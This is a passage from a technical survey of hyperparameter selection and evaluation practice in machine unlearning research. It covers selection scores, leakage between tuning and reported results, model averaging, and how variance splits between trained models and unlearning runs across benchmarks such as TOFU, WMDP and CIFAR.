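$$S = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{util}}, \qquad S_{\text{util}} = \max\{0,\; E_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}}^{\text{original}}\}.$$

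Here $E_{\text{val}}$ is the unlearned model's error on the validation images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on preserving accuracy. The first term depends on the purpose of the request:

$$S_{\text{goal}} = \begin{cases} \left|\ell_f - \ell_{\text{val},f}\right| & \text{for privacy},\\ -E_f & \text{for bias removal}. \end{cases}$$

For privacy, the forgotten images should look like images the model has never seen, so the score compares the average loss $\ell_f$ on the forget set with the average loss $\ell_{\text{val},f}$ on validation images from the same classes. For bias removal, a higher error $E_f$ on the forget set gives a better score.

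The score depends heavily on $\lambda$. For bias removal, Alon and Dar use 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, one more percentage point of forget-set error makes up for one point of lost validation accuracy, and at 0.3 it makes up for 2.3 points. For privacy they mostly use 0.1 and 0.2, but there the first term is a difference in loss instead of an error rate. At 0.1, narrowing the loss gap by 0.01 makes up for nine points of lost accuracy. A paper that uses such a score should therefore state $\lambda$ and the units along with the result.

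The test images played no part in the selection, so tuning did not bias the reported test error. The reported privacy score is the accuracy of an attack that uses loss to tell forgotten images from test images. Reusing the forgotten images here is fair for a single request, because those are the images the request is meant to protect. However, the selection score compares only averages, so it can miss a model whose losses on the forgotten images are unusually spread out. For bias removal, the reported result is the same forget-set error that guided the selection. It counts every error on those images but doesn't show whether the bias is gone from other images.

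Computing the privacy score also requires fresh images from the same classes, which are close to the kind of data that Dorna and colleagues rule out. Such images are easy to set aside from a large labelled collection, but when the request is to delete one person's records, there may be no comparable data to set aside.

The tuning takes a lot of computation. Tuning all five methods once for a single larger network took 173 runs, and the whole study, with its many network widths and three random seeds, took 64,656. For four of the five methods, Alon and Dar also kept the best epoch of each run, so they chose among more candidates than there were runs.

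### Accuracy floors without retraining

Dolgova and Stich use a simpler rule that needs no retrained reference. In their main experiment they delete half the "couch" images from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. They discard any configuration with an accuracy of 90% or less on the retained training images, or 70% or less on the retained couches. Among the rest, they take the one with the lowest accuracy on the forget set:

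$$\hat{\Psi} = \arg\min_{\Psi} A_f(\Psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_r(\Psi) > 0.9, \;\; A_{r,\text{couch}}(\Psi) > 0.7.$$

If no configuration passes, they choose the one with the highest overall accuracy on the retained images. The rule requires almost nothing beyond the unlearning runs.

The rule's weakness is that it always favours lower accuracy on the forget set, even below that of the retrained model, which still recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches because it had learned from the couches that remained. Dolgova and Stich's own method trains a small helper model on retained images and uses its predictions as the new labels for the forget set. They trained helper models on the retained images most similar to the forget set, on random ones and on the least similar ones, and the resulting models recognised 53.4%, 20.0% and 15.9% of the deleted couches, respectively. All three pass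 both floors, so the rule would pick the last, which is the furthest from the retrained model's 47.4%.

Dolgova and Stich trained the helper on similar images for theoretical reasons and did not use the rule for this choice. They report that tuning to match the helper's accuracy on the forget set leads to much the same settings as the rule. The helper recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, very close to the retrained model's accuracy, so it could provide an estimate of where to stop without much computation. The evidence comes from small image classifiers and a forget set of similar images.

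The selection rule uses forget-set and retain-set accuracy, which are also among the reported results. The results include two further measures that the rule doesn't use: test accuracy and resistance to a membership attack, which tries to detect whether an image was in the training data. The main measure is the average gap from the retrained model across all four numbers, so it is partly independent of the selection. However, Dolgova and Stich did use test accuracy to choose the saved versions of the original and retrained models.

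### A cheap surrogate and a two-stage search

Yüce and colleagues select with one kind of score and report another. During the search they maximise the difference in extraction strength between the retain set and the forget set,

$$\text{ES}_\Delta = \text{ES}_r - \text{ES}_f,$$

which needs no outside judge. For the final models, they have a language model grade answers to paraphrased questions. Some of the questions come with retained questions and answers in front, in case these jog the model's memory. The worst grade for each forgotten fact gives $J_f$, and the average grade on retained facts gives $J_r$. The published score is

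$$\text{UQ} = \left[\,\left[1-\frac{J_f}{J_f^{\text{original}}}\right]_+ - \left[1-\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{original}}}\right]_+\,\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A score of 1, reported as 100, means that the model gave away nothing about the forgotten facts and lost nothing else.

The search on TOFU has two stages. The first runs 50 trials per method on a language model with about one billion parameters, starting from the settings that the method's paper recommends. The second applies the best settings to a model with eight billion parameters and tries five learning rates. The split is mainly to save money, because one pass of the judged evaluation costs about $180.

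A poor surrogate can lead the search to a worse model, but a surrogate score that is high by chance inflates the judged score only to the extent that the two measures share errors. The surrogate here seems to separate good results poorly. Two methods on the small model had nearly equal $\text{ES}_\Delta$ values, 0.712 and 0.717, but judged scores of 35.4 and 78.1. The surrogate may work better for comparing configurations of one method. Yüce and colleagues judged only the final models, so we can't tell from their results whether a rejected configuration would have scored higher.

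Some leakage remains because the judged questions, though newly worded, ask about the same facts that guided the search. The result on the 400-question set therefore still applies to only one request. The procedure also left some room for judgement. On a second benchmark, about real public figures, Yüce and colleagues rejected the top trial of one method because it had forgotten too little, and used the second-best. They disclose this exception, and the two trials had similar selection scores (0.485 and 0.465), but another team might not make the same manual choice.

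### Rules frozen before the analysis

Researchers can also choose the selection rule after seeing which one gives the best result. Yang and Yeung guard against this by fixing and recording their rules before running the analysis, though a rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. They first required each unlearned model to stay within limits of 0.5 nats on two kinds of damage, and only 3 of the 820 versions passed all the tests. After writing down what each outcome would mean, they ran the retrained references through the same tests. The references passed in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, so Yang and Yeung dropped the limits.

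Their second rule ties the limits to $\delta$, the variation between repeated retrainings in the same model family. A candidate must

- show no clear sign of knowing the forgotten facts better than facts it never learned,
- have a typical loss on the forgotten facts within $\delta$ of the retrained reference,
- do little more damage to retained facts than this variation would explain,
- return close to the original model after briefly relearning the forgotten facts.

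The rule selects nothing if no candidate passes. It accepted 38 candidates in 15 of the 45 combinations. Of those candidates, 29 came from the family with the largest $\delta$. Applying the smallest $\delta$ to every family cut the total to four.

The first test also shows how the tuning budget determines the amount of held-out data needed. It ranks a candidate's results on $m$ forgotten facts against those on $n$ never-learned facts, so its smallest possible p-value is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. With $K$ candidates and a correction for multiple comparisons at the 5% level, the test can reject a candidate only if

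$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{0.05}.$$

For 20 candidates, the right-hand side is 400. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, the left-hand side is only 70, so the test could not reject any of the 820 versions, however much they retained. With 16 never-learned facts, the left-hand side is 4,845, and the test rejected 498 versions.

Writing rules down in advance takes little effort, but these rules need a lot of compute to apply. They require a retrained reference for every combination and a short relearning run for every candidate, which was feasible because the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. A developer handling a real request could not apply the second rule, since its limits depend on the retrained reference.

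Yang and Yeung also held back a pool of question wordings and scored it once, on models whose true state they knew. The first test rejected the original model, which still retained the facts, in all 45 combinations, and accepted the retrained reference in 44. The evidence for the full selection rule is weaker. They designed it after the first one had failed, and applied it to the same stored candidates. On held-out wordings, its choices averaged 0.80 nats from the reference, compared with 5.17 when choosing by the familiar wordings. But the rule selects partly for that closeness, a circularity Yang and Yeung acknowledge. They write that a clean comparison would fix one candidate per combination and then score it on a second set of untouched questions, which they leave to future work.

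## How published studies choose their settings

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier unlearning benchmarks for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Five of them (MMUBench, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, UMU-Bench and OFFSIDE) used the same configuration for every unlearning method. FIUBench and PEBench tuned each method separately. The comparison lists no selection method for PULSE.

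None of the eight had a full split between training and test data. In five, the forget and retain scores came from the same examples the methods had trained on. The other three had a partial split. MMUBench and PEBench, for example, held back part of the forget set for testing but none of the retain set. Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training examples may be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a password. But photographs of a landmark vary in angle and background, so a model that no longer recognises the pictures used in unlearning may still recognise a new one.

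The counts for settings are less certain than they look. Where a paper did not explain its settings, Chew and colleagues went by the released code. If the code has one set of values, every method probably ran with them, but the developers may have chosen them through a search. Chew and colleagues also list PEBench as tuned per method in their table but cite it as an example of identical settings in their introduction. If the introduction is right, six benchmarks used a shared configuration and only one tuned each method.

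### Why a shared configuration is the opposite fault

A shared configuration tends to understate how well some methods perform, while best-case tuning tends to overstate it for all of them. Suppose two methods are equally good at their best, but one needs a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the other $10^{-4}$. If a researcher runs both at $10^{-5}$, the second may score poorly because the rate is too low to change the model much. With best-case tuning, both methods run at suitable rates, but each published score is the highest of several and so is partly due to luck.

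A shared configuration can favour the method it suits. When Chew and colleagues compared two methods at two shared learning rates, a different method won at each rate. Best-case tuning can favour the method with more trials or noisier scores. Both problems can occur in the same study when researchers tune their own method and then run the baselines with the configuration that worked best for it.

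A shared configuration has an advantage if researchers fix it before seeing any results, because selection then inflates none of the scores. They lose this advantage if they try several shared configurations and publish the one that gives the clearest result.

### Run lengths and settings on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Chew and colleagues describe shared configurations as common practice in text-only unlearning, citing TOFU. TOFU's baselines ran for a fixed five epochs regardless of score, but a method that did badly after five epochs might have done better after three or eight.

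MUSE stopped each run once its retain-set performance fell below that of the retrained reference, with a limit of ten epochs. This rule selects the model using one of the scores that MUSE reports. It still leaves little room for a lucky result, because it takes the first epoch below a fixed threshold instead of the best of the ten.

WMDP has no retrained reference, so this rule can't be used there. Researchers can sometimes avoid tuning, because the makers of WMDP released a version of Zephyr-7B already unlearned with RMU. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) used this model unchanged in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. For three of the four other methods they tested on Zephyr-7B, they also used weights released by the methods' authors. Using released weights shows each method as its own authors tuned it, but it also carries over any differences in how much effort those authors put into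 tuning.

On another model, Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues tuned four of the five methods themselves. They looked for the sharpest fall in WMDP accuracy with the least loss on MMLU, the general exam, and they report both scores as results. They do not state how much MMLU loss they would accept for a given fall in WMDP accuracy. For computer security, the RMU configuration they chose lowered WMDP accuracy from 44.4% to 26.6% and MMLU accuracy from 60.1% to 23.0%, slightly below random guessing. The fifth method, ELM, for which they used released weights, left the same model with 30.2% on WMDP and 53.9% on MMLU. Every RMU configuration they tried may have done similar damage, or their rule may have put nearly all its weight on forgetting. Readers would need the results of the rejected configurations to tell which.

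### What five recent papers disclose

Three papers that propose new methods give further examples:

- Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, remove invented people from multimodal models while trying not to bias the model for or against a demographic group.
- Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, remove passwords, email addresses and similar strings from models that write code.
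- Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, work mainly on image classifiers and concentrate the changes in layers that appear stable.

The table compares these three papers with the two benchmark studies. Five papers are not a representative sample, so the table can't show how common any practice is. "Not stated" means that the authors don't mention the item where they describe their settings. This is not a sign of bad faith, and they may have handled the matter well. Authors may also have done runs that they don't report, and none of these disclosures shows how much the selection raised a score.

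| Study | Range searched | Trials for new method and baselines | Selection score | Is selection data separate from reported data? | Seeds or repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues | Four learning rates for most methods, plus three values of one extra setting for some | No new method; four or six configurations each | Retain score minus forget score on training examples | Yes: new images and reworded questions about the same subjects | One seed |
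| Orsingher and colleagues | Learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ | Number not stated; equal running time for all methods | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chu and colleagues | Five learning rates; five values for each of three loss weights | Number not stated; one learning rate given for all methods | Mainly coding ability after unlearning | No: the same coding test supplies the reported utility | Five runs on random forget sets |
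| Diamant and colleagues | Two to four learning rates, plus other settings | No new method; up to 98 configurations for RMU and 12 for another method, none where they used released weights | WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy | No for these two scores; yes for a new set of safe questions | Not stated |
| Partohaghighi and colleagues | One shared configuration for methods that modify a trained model | No search described for the main results | None for settings; distance from the retrained reference helps decide when to stop | No: they also report this distance | Five seeds |

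### Equal time and unequal numbers of trials

Orsingher and colleagues gave every method the same running time, so a slow method could not gain by training for longer. They set the limit to the time that gradient difference took to make one pass through the forget set and one through a retain sample twice as large. That run used about 4% to 15% of the compute needed to teach the model about the invented people. Because the limit is the length of a single run, it seems to apply to each run, not to the whole search.

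The number of runs still matters because they kept the best one. Trying one learning rate per factor of ten would cover their range in five trials, while a finer search might take 50, and its best result could owe more to luck. Yüce and colleagues, by contrast, state that each method got 50 trials in the first stage of their search.

Orsingher and colleagues report their main results for two models and two kinds of forget set. They average several measures of how far each method is from the ideal outcome. Their method beats the best baseline that doesn't use group labels by 0.42 to 1.54 points. They give each result as a single number with no measure of spread, so readers can't judge whether the smallest lead would hold if the experiment were repeated.

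Chew and colleagues list every value they tried for their own benchmark, GEMMU, along with the values they chose. They rank configurations by

$$\text{selection score} = \bar{R}_{\text{train}} - \bar{F}_{\text{train}},$$

where $\bar{R}_{\text{train}}$ and $\bar{F}_{\text{train}}$ are the average scores on the retained and forgotten examples used in training. They score each of the eight epochs in a run and keep the best, so a method with four learning rates has 32 candidates on each group of subjects. The test images and test questions play no part in this choice, which means that luck in the search can't directly raise the published scores.

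The full lists also let readers check whether the ranges were wide enough. Chew and colleagues chose a learning rate on two models for each of the eight methods that use one. Of these 16 choices, 12 are at an end of the range searched, 11 of them at the top. Some methods might therefore have done better with a higher learning rate, even though the study tuned every method.

### Which data guide the choice

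Chu and colleagues average their results over five runs, each with its own random forget set of 32 code samples, which makes it harder for one convenient forget set to produce a good result. They chose the three loss weights by what they call a systematic grid search, but they don't state whether they tried every combination of values or changed one weight at a time. With five values per weight, the first method takes 125 configurations and the second takes 13.

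One study judged its settings by HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that it also used to measure retained ability. On the largest model, the new method kept almost 100% of the original score, while the two baselines kept 86% and 71%. Luck in choosing settings probably doesn't explain a gap this large. But all three methods appear to have used the same learning rate, and the published analysis of settings is about the new method, so the baselines might have done better with their own learning rates.

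Diamant and colleagues also chose settings using scores that they report, but they added 100 safe questions per subject that are close to the hazardous material. The RMU configuration chosen for computer security lowered accuracy on these questions from 97% to 25%. Because the questions played no part in the selection, this drop is better evidence of side effects than the drop on MMLU.

A study can also choose a setting to produce a described behaviour. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the preceding words. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the attention is spread. They choose it for each task, high enough to suppress the facts in the forget set but low enough to keep the answers coherent, and give the details in an appendix.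 A developer with a single unlearning request would do much the same, and someone with a different request would have to choose the temperature again.

### Stopping rules that affect the comparison

Chu and colleagues treat a sample as forgotten once the model reproduces it no better than code it has never seen, so they don't need a retrained model for comparison. For their largest model, however, some of the unseen code comes from HumanEval, so the same benchmark helps to set the forgetting threshold, choose the settings and measure retained ability.

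The methods also stop at different distances below the threshold. On one smaller model, CodeGen-350M-Mono, the threshold was 48.8% of tokens predicted correctly. The new method stopped at 45.1%, while the two baselines stopped at 25.5% and 18.7%. The new method preserved 97% of the model's coding ability, compared with 88% and 79% for the baselines, but some of this advantage may come from less forgetting. On the largest model, the new method caused the most forgetting and still preserved the most coding ability, so less forgetting can't explain its lead there.

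Partohaghighi and colleagues measure forgetting by the largest difference between the predictions of the unlearned model and the retrained reference on any forgotten example:

$$\epsilon_{\text{pred}} = \max_{x \in D_f} \left\lVert p_{\text{unlearned}}(\cdot \mid x) - p_{\text{retrained}}(\cdot \mid x) \right\rVert_1.$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all classes. When the paper defines the method, it describes stopping on this distance as optional and meant only for analysis. In the experiments, however, it lists $\epsilon_{\text{pred}} \le 0.05$ as one of two conditions for stopping. The other is that the parameters are within 0.0001 of their starting values, which is most likely to hold at the start of a run.

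They also report $\epsilon_{\text{pred}}$ as a main result. If it fluctuates during training, this stopping rule can end a run at a favourable moment, even though nobody has searched over learning rates. They repeat each experiment with five seeds and publish the spread, but averaging over seeds would not remove this advantage because it can recur with every seed.

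## How far results move when settings or random seeds change

Most unlearning papers publish one result per method and leave out the other results from the hyperparameter search. A few studies show how much results vary, either by changing the settings of a single method or by repeating the experiment with the same settings and different random seeds.

### A loss that improves while the model gets worse

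Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, asked why tuning takes so many attempts. They ran gradient difference on TOFU's 400-question forget set with a Llama model of one billion parameters, varying the learning rate and the seed. They scored each model by its distance from the ideal of no recall on the forget set and full recall on the retain set:

$$\text{DS} = 100\sqrt{\text{ES}_f^2 + (1-\text{ES}_r)^2},$$

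where $\text{ES}_f$ and $\text{ES}_r$ are extraction strength on the two sets. Lower is better. A model that forgets everything scores 100, and so does a model that still recites everything.

They then mapped the training loss and this score across the parameter space between the original model and the unlearned ones. As distance from the original increased, the loss changed steadily in one direction, while the score improved and then got worse. A falling loss therefore does not show whether the model has passed the best point. NPO has the same problem, as does WGA, which gives less weight to words the model has already forgotten. With both methods, the score changed rapidly while the loss changed little, although their default settings started closer to the best region. At the same settings, Qwen models forgot more aggressively than Llama models.

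A researcher therefore has to finish a run and test the model to find out whether the settings were good. In an example from Yang and colleagues, finding a good configuration takes up to seven runs, and a new model or dataset takes another six. They also gave every method seven runs on TOFU, so that number does not measure how many runs a method needs. Seven runs cover only a small share of the combinations in the ranges they list. Gradient difference has 36 combinations, from three learning rates, three loss weights and four seeds, and SatImp, which has two more settings, has 324.

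Seven runs were not enough to get a good result from gradient difference. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the best run had an extraction strength of 0.079 on the forget set but only 0.168 on the retain set. Its score of 83.6 was not much better than that of a model that has forgotten everything.

### Averaging models instead of training more of them

Yang and colleagues propose to average the parameters of a few models instead of training new ones. Their method for the start of a search, EfficientSoup, has three steps:

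1. Train two unlearned models with the default settings and different seeds.
2. Mix the better one, $\theta_1$, with the original model $\theta_o$ to get $(1-t)\,\theta_o + t\,\theta_1$, and look for the best $t$ with a binary search.
3. Mix the result with the second unlearned model in the same way, keeping the best model found at any point.

Step 2 undoes part of the unlearning. If a run has gone too far, moving back towards the original model at first restores retained knowledge faster than the forgotten facts. On the three-billion-parameter model, the procedure lowered the score for gradient difference from 83.6 to 25.2. Extraction strength rose to 0.749 on the retain set and fell to 0.019 on the forget set. Gradient difference could therefore perform much better on this model than it did in the best of seven tuned runs.

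Mixing two unlearned models helps for a different reason. Suppose that near the best model $\theta^*$, the squared score grows with the squared distance from $\theta^*$, measured so that directions with no effect on the score count for nothing. If two models lie at the same distance $s$ and the cosine of the angle between their errors is $\rho$, the squared distance of their midpoint is

$$\left\lVert \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{s^2 + s^2 + 2\rho s^2}{4} = s^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

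Averaging halves the excess when the errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) but doesn't reduce it when they are identical. If every candidate has forgotten too little, they share the same error, and averaging can't remove it. The argument also doesn't hold for a collapsed model, which lies outside the region where the approximation is valid.

A second method, PerformanceSoup, combines finished runs at the end of a search. It adds them to a weighted average one by one, from best to worst, and drops any run that makes the average worse. Dropping bad runs appears to matter most. For gradient difference on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best single run scored 79.8 and a plain average of the candidates scored 80.1. Leaving out the harmful runs lowered the average's score to 46.7, and also giving better runs more weight lowered it to 42.6.

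EfficientSoup used about 70% less computing time than the ordinary search, mostly because it trained two models instead of seven. It would save less than a third compared with a three-run search.

### The search uses the reported scores

Yang and colleagues choose the averages on the same data that they use for the published results. The selection score uses extraction strength on the forget set and the retain set, and the detailed results list those two numbers for the chosen model. Both numbers also count toward the main reported measure, an overall quality score out of 10. The researchers sometimes call the selection score a validation proxy, but they describe no separate validation questions for TOFU. On WMDP and MUSE, they had no less demanding substitute for the full evaluation, so they used the reported scores to choose among candidates.

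Both methods keep the best model they evaluate, so neither can do worse than its candidates on the selection score, even if averaging is useless. PerformanceSoup also scores 13 models, while the ordinary search scores seven, and this difference could raise the best result by about 0.3 standard deviations through luck alone. Luck might explain the smallest gains, such as a rise in overall quality from 8.39 to 8.45 for a method called BS-T, but it can't explain a change from 83.6 to 25.2.

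The search also tunes the random seed. A developer who needs one good model can reasonably try four seeds and keep the best result. But while a tuned learning rate can help the next user, there is no reason to expect a seed that works well on one forget set to work well on another. Any gain from choosing the seed should therefore disappear on a new forget set.

GPT-4o graded the answers to forget-set questions for qualities such as fluency and relevance, and the search did not use these grades. With EfficientSoup, these grades rose in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model on the 400-question set, so the improvement is unlikely to be only an artefact of selection, although the grades come from the same forget set used for selection.

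The overall quality score is a weaker guide. It is the root mean square of a forgetting score and a retention score, so a model with perfect forgetting and no retention would score $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1. After averaging, gradient difference on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 7.16, but GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers only 0.50 out of 10.

### SCRUB and SSD on corrupted images

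*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), an older study of image classifiers, reported the rejected runs as well as the selected ones. It examined cases where a developer discovers that some training images were tampered with but can identify only part of them. In one test, 1% of the training images had a small white patch and the wrong label, which taught the model to misclassify any image with that patch. In another, half of the cat and dog images had their labels swapped. The aim was to make the model classify new images of the affected kind correctly again.

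SCRUB had eight configurations, each with a different value of one weight, from 0.001 to 10. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) changes the model's parameters without further training. It estimates how important each parameter is to the forget set and to the retained data, and shrinks the parameter if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold. SSD had 50 configurations, which combined ten thresholds, from 0.1 to a million, with five strengths of shrinking.

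On the white-patch test, SSD was highly sensitive to its settings. Some configurations restored accuracy even when the developer had identified only 10% of the tampered images, but many others did not. Successful removal also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about nine points on average. Only a few of the configurations that best preserved accuracy also removed the effect of the patch.

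In the cats-and-dogs test, none of the 50 configurations beat the original model. This is much better evidence of failure than one bad run, but the search was less thorough than it looks. Goel and colleagues plotted the importance ratios for this test and found none above 200. If that holds for all the models they tested, a threshold of 500 or more selects no parameters, so half of the configurations left the model unchanged and the conclusion rests on the other 25.

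SCRUB's sensitivity to its weight setting depended on the task. On the cats and dogs task, accuracy improved gradually as the developer identified more of the wrong labels, whichever weight setting was used. On the white-patch test, SCRUB worked only with particular weight settings, and only when most of the tampered images were known.

In the main results, Goel and colleagues chose the best configuration separately for each data point. A curve that runs from 10% to 100% of the tampered images identified may therefore combine ten different configurations. It shows what the method could achieve if tuned again at each point, rather than how a single configuration would perform along the whole curve. Luck had little direct effect on the reported accuracy, because they selected configurations using validation accuracy and the share of known tampered images whose predicted class had changed, then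 reported results on test images. A weakness of this selection score is that it also rewards a model for moving from one wrong answer to another.

### Similar accuracy with different privacy

Settings that bring a model close to a retrained reference in accuracy can still leave very different amounts of information about the forgotten data in the model. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) tuned several methods with a grid search for each kind of forget set, to try to match the reference's accuracy on forgotten, remaining and test images. They then attacked the unlearned models, trying to distinguish unlearned images from images that were never in the training data.

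The main measure is the share of unlearned images that the attack detects when it wrongly flags only 1% of other images. Random guessing would detect 1%. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model had strongly memorised only some of the images in the forget set, and the attack targeted those. Accuracy on the forget set differed from the reference's by 7.5 points for SCRUB and 7.75 points for a method based on gradient ascent, but the attack detected 8.5% of the targeted images after SCRUB and 22.8% after gradient ascent.

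A researcher who selected by the accuracy difference would have considered these two results equally good. The same could happen within a sweep of one method, since many configurations may have similar average accuracy. Accuracy can stay flat over a range of learning rates while privacy changes a great deal, so a claim that a method is stable applies only to the scores that were plotted.

### When settings make little difference

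Some settings matter less. One method in the privacy study removes information by setting many of the model's parameters to zero, which makes the model sparse. It left the model with 45.1% accuracy on strongly memorised images that should have been kept, against 96.2% for the retrained reference. Naderloui and colleagues suspected the high sparsity, about 60%, but lowering it to 7% changed accuracy on these images by only one or two points. The two values are far enough apart to suggest that sparsity was not the main cause, although the comparison covers only those values and one outcome.

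The eight weights for SCRUB also span a factor of 10,000. But Goel and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0025 and the number of steps at 1,000. They had lowered the learning rate because the original value made training unstable. Their results on cats and dogs are therefore evidence that SCRUB tolerates changes in this one weight, but not that it needs little tuning. For three other approaches, including full retraining, they reused the settings from ordinary training because those worked well. That may have been sensible, but it provides no evidence of stability.

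Model averaging looked stable too. When Yang and colleagues averaged two models with different seeds, learning rates or loss weights, overall quality stayed between 7.69 and 7.78. The test covered a narrow range of settings, with learning rates and loss weights that each differed by a factor of two, and it used one method on one model. The number of halvings in the binary search mattered more. Going from two to four raised quality from 7.14 to 7.78, and a fifth halving made no difference.

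A method's results may also vary little across settings because it fails at all of them. Goel and colleagues describe SCRUB as not very sensitive to its settings when half of the tampered images have been identified. On the white-patch test, however, SCRUB worked only when the developer had identified most of the tampered images, so its results with half identified were probably similar because they were all poor.

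A convincing test of stability would extend the range of settings until the method clearly forgets too little at one end and clearly damages the model at the other, showing how wide the good region is. A narrower range may miss the point at which the method breaks down. It may also miss the best setting, as may have happened with the GEMMU learning rates that ended at the top of their range.

### How much depends on the original model

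Results also vary between runs with the same settings. In the privacy study, the 8.5% figure for SCRUB came from one training and unlearning run, with the best unlearned model chosen for the evaluation. The average over ten runs, in what appears to be the same set-up, was 11.8%. The attack's overall accuracy moved the other way, from 68.3% to 65.5%, so the differences look more like noise than a consistent bias.

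Researchers often repeat the unlearning run several times with different seeds and report the spread, but they usually start every repeat from the same trained model. That model also depends on chance, through its random initial parameters and the random order of its training examples. To measure how much this matters, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each task, changing only the seed, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier.

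The table gives the typical variation in accuracy on the forgotten class, in percentage points. Each figure is the square root of a variance averaged over several classes. Some tasks removed a whole class, and others removed one subclass, such as one kind of animal, from a broader group.

| Method | Whole class: between trained models | Whole class: between unlearning runs | Subclass: between trained models | Subclass: between unlearning runs |
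|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (corrected code) | 21.3 | 0 | 17.2 | 0 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Random Labels | about 0 | about 0 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

Results often varied more with the original model than with the unlearning run. But for Random Labels, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images, the unlearning run mattered much more on subclasses, and neither mattered on whole classes. The variance also differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For SSD on whole classes, the standard deviation of the variance across classes was larger than its mean.

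SSD is the clearest example of why researchers should train several models. It involves no randomness once the model is fixed, so ten runs on one model give the same result. A researcher could mistake this for perfect reliability, even though the result on another model might differ by 20 points.

The SSD results also show that suitable settings can depend on the code. The original program averaged gradients over a batch of images before squaring them, although the method's definition squares each image's gradient before averaging. Lanyon and colleagues corrected this without retuning the settings, and the variation in forget accuracy between models rose from about 0.3 points to 21.3 for whole-class forgetting. Part of the increase may come from using a threshold that suited the old code.

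They also tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with five trained models and one unlearning run each. For some methods, including gradient ascent, utility and forget quality covered nearly the whole possible range. This is weaker evidence than the image experiments because, with one run per model, variation from training cannot be separated from variation from unlearning. Forget quality is also a noisy p-value, and this test used the 40-question forget set.

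### The variance of an average over models and runs

The effect of more repeats follows from a short calculation. Suppose a researcher trains $I$ models and unlearns each of them $J$ times with different seeds. The score of run $j$ on model $i$ is

$$Z_{ij} = \mu + A_i + B_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all possible models and runs, $A_i$ is how far model $i$'s own average lies from $\mu$, and $B_{ij}$ is how far this run lies from that model's average. Write $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ for the variance of $A_i$ and $\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2$ for the average variance of $B_{ij}$. The mean of all $IJ$ scores is

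$$\bar Z = \mu + \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} A_i + \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} B_{ij}.$$

The first sum contains $I$ independent terms and the second contains $IJ$ uncorrelated ones. The two sums are also uncorrelated with each other, because $B_{ij}$ averages zero for every model. Their variances therefore add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{IJ}.$$

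More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. Take a score between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between trained models and 0.02 between unlearning runs. The standard error, the square root of this variance, is then:

| Trained models ($I$) | Unlearning runs per model ($J$) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.014 |

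A thousand unlearning runs on one model give no more accurate a result than ten. Splitting ten runs across five models, with two runs each, halves the error compared with doing all ten on one model.

The single-model design also gives a misleading error bar for claims about the method. The spread between the ten runs alone gives a standard error of $0.02/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.006, but the true figure for such claims is more than six times larger. The 0.006 figure is right for a developer who only wants to know how the method performs on that particular model.

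Comparisons between methods may be less affected. If two methods start from the same trained models and both do better on the same ones, the term $A_i$ partly cancels in the difference between their scores. It doesn't cancel if the starting model affects the two methods differently.

The best split between models and runs depends on what each costs. Let $c_{\text{train}}$ be the cost of training a model and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ the cost of one unlearning run with its tests. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

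$$\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right)\left(c_{\text{train}} + J\,c_{\text{unlearn}}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $J$ to zero gives

$$J = \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}.$$

In the example, if training takes 50 times as long as unlearning, $J$ is about 3.5, so three or four unlearning runs per model would be best. On TOFU the two times are much closer. Lanyon and colleagues trained their Llama model on the invented authors in about ten minutes, and Yang and colleagues took about ten minutes for one run of gradient difference on a model of the same size. If those timings are comparable, the formula gives 0.5, so it would be best to do one run on each of as many models as the budget allows.

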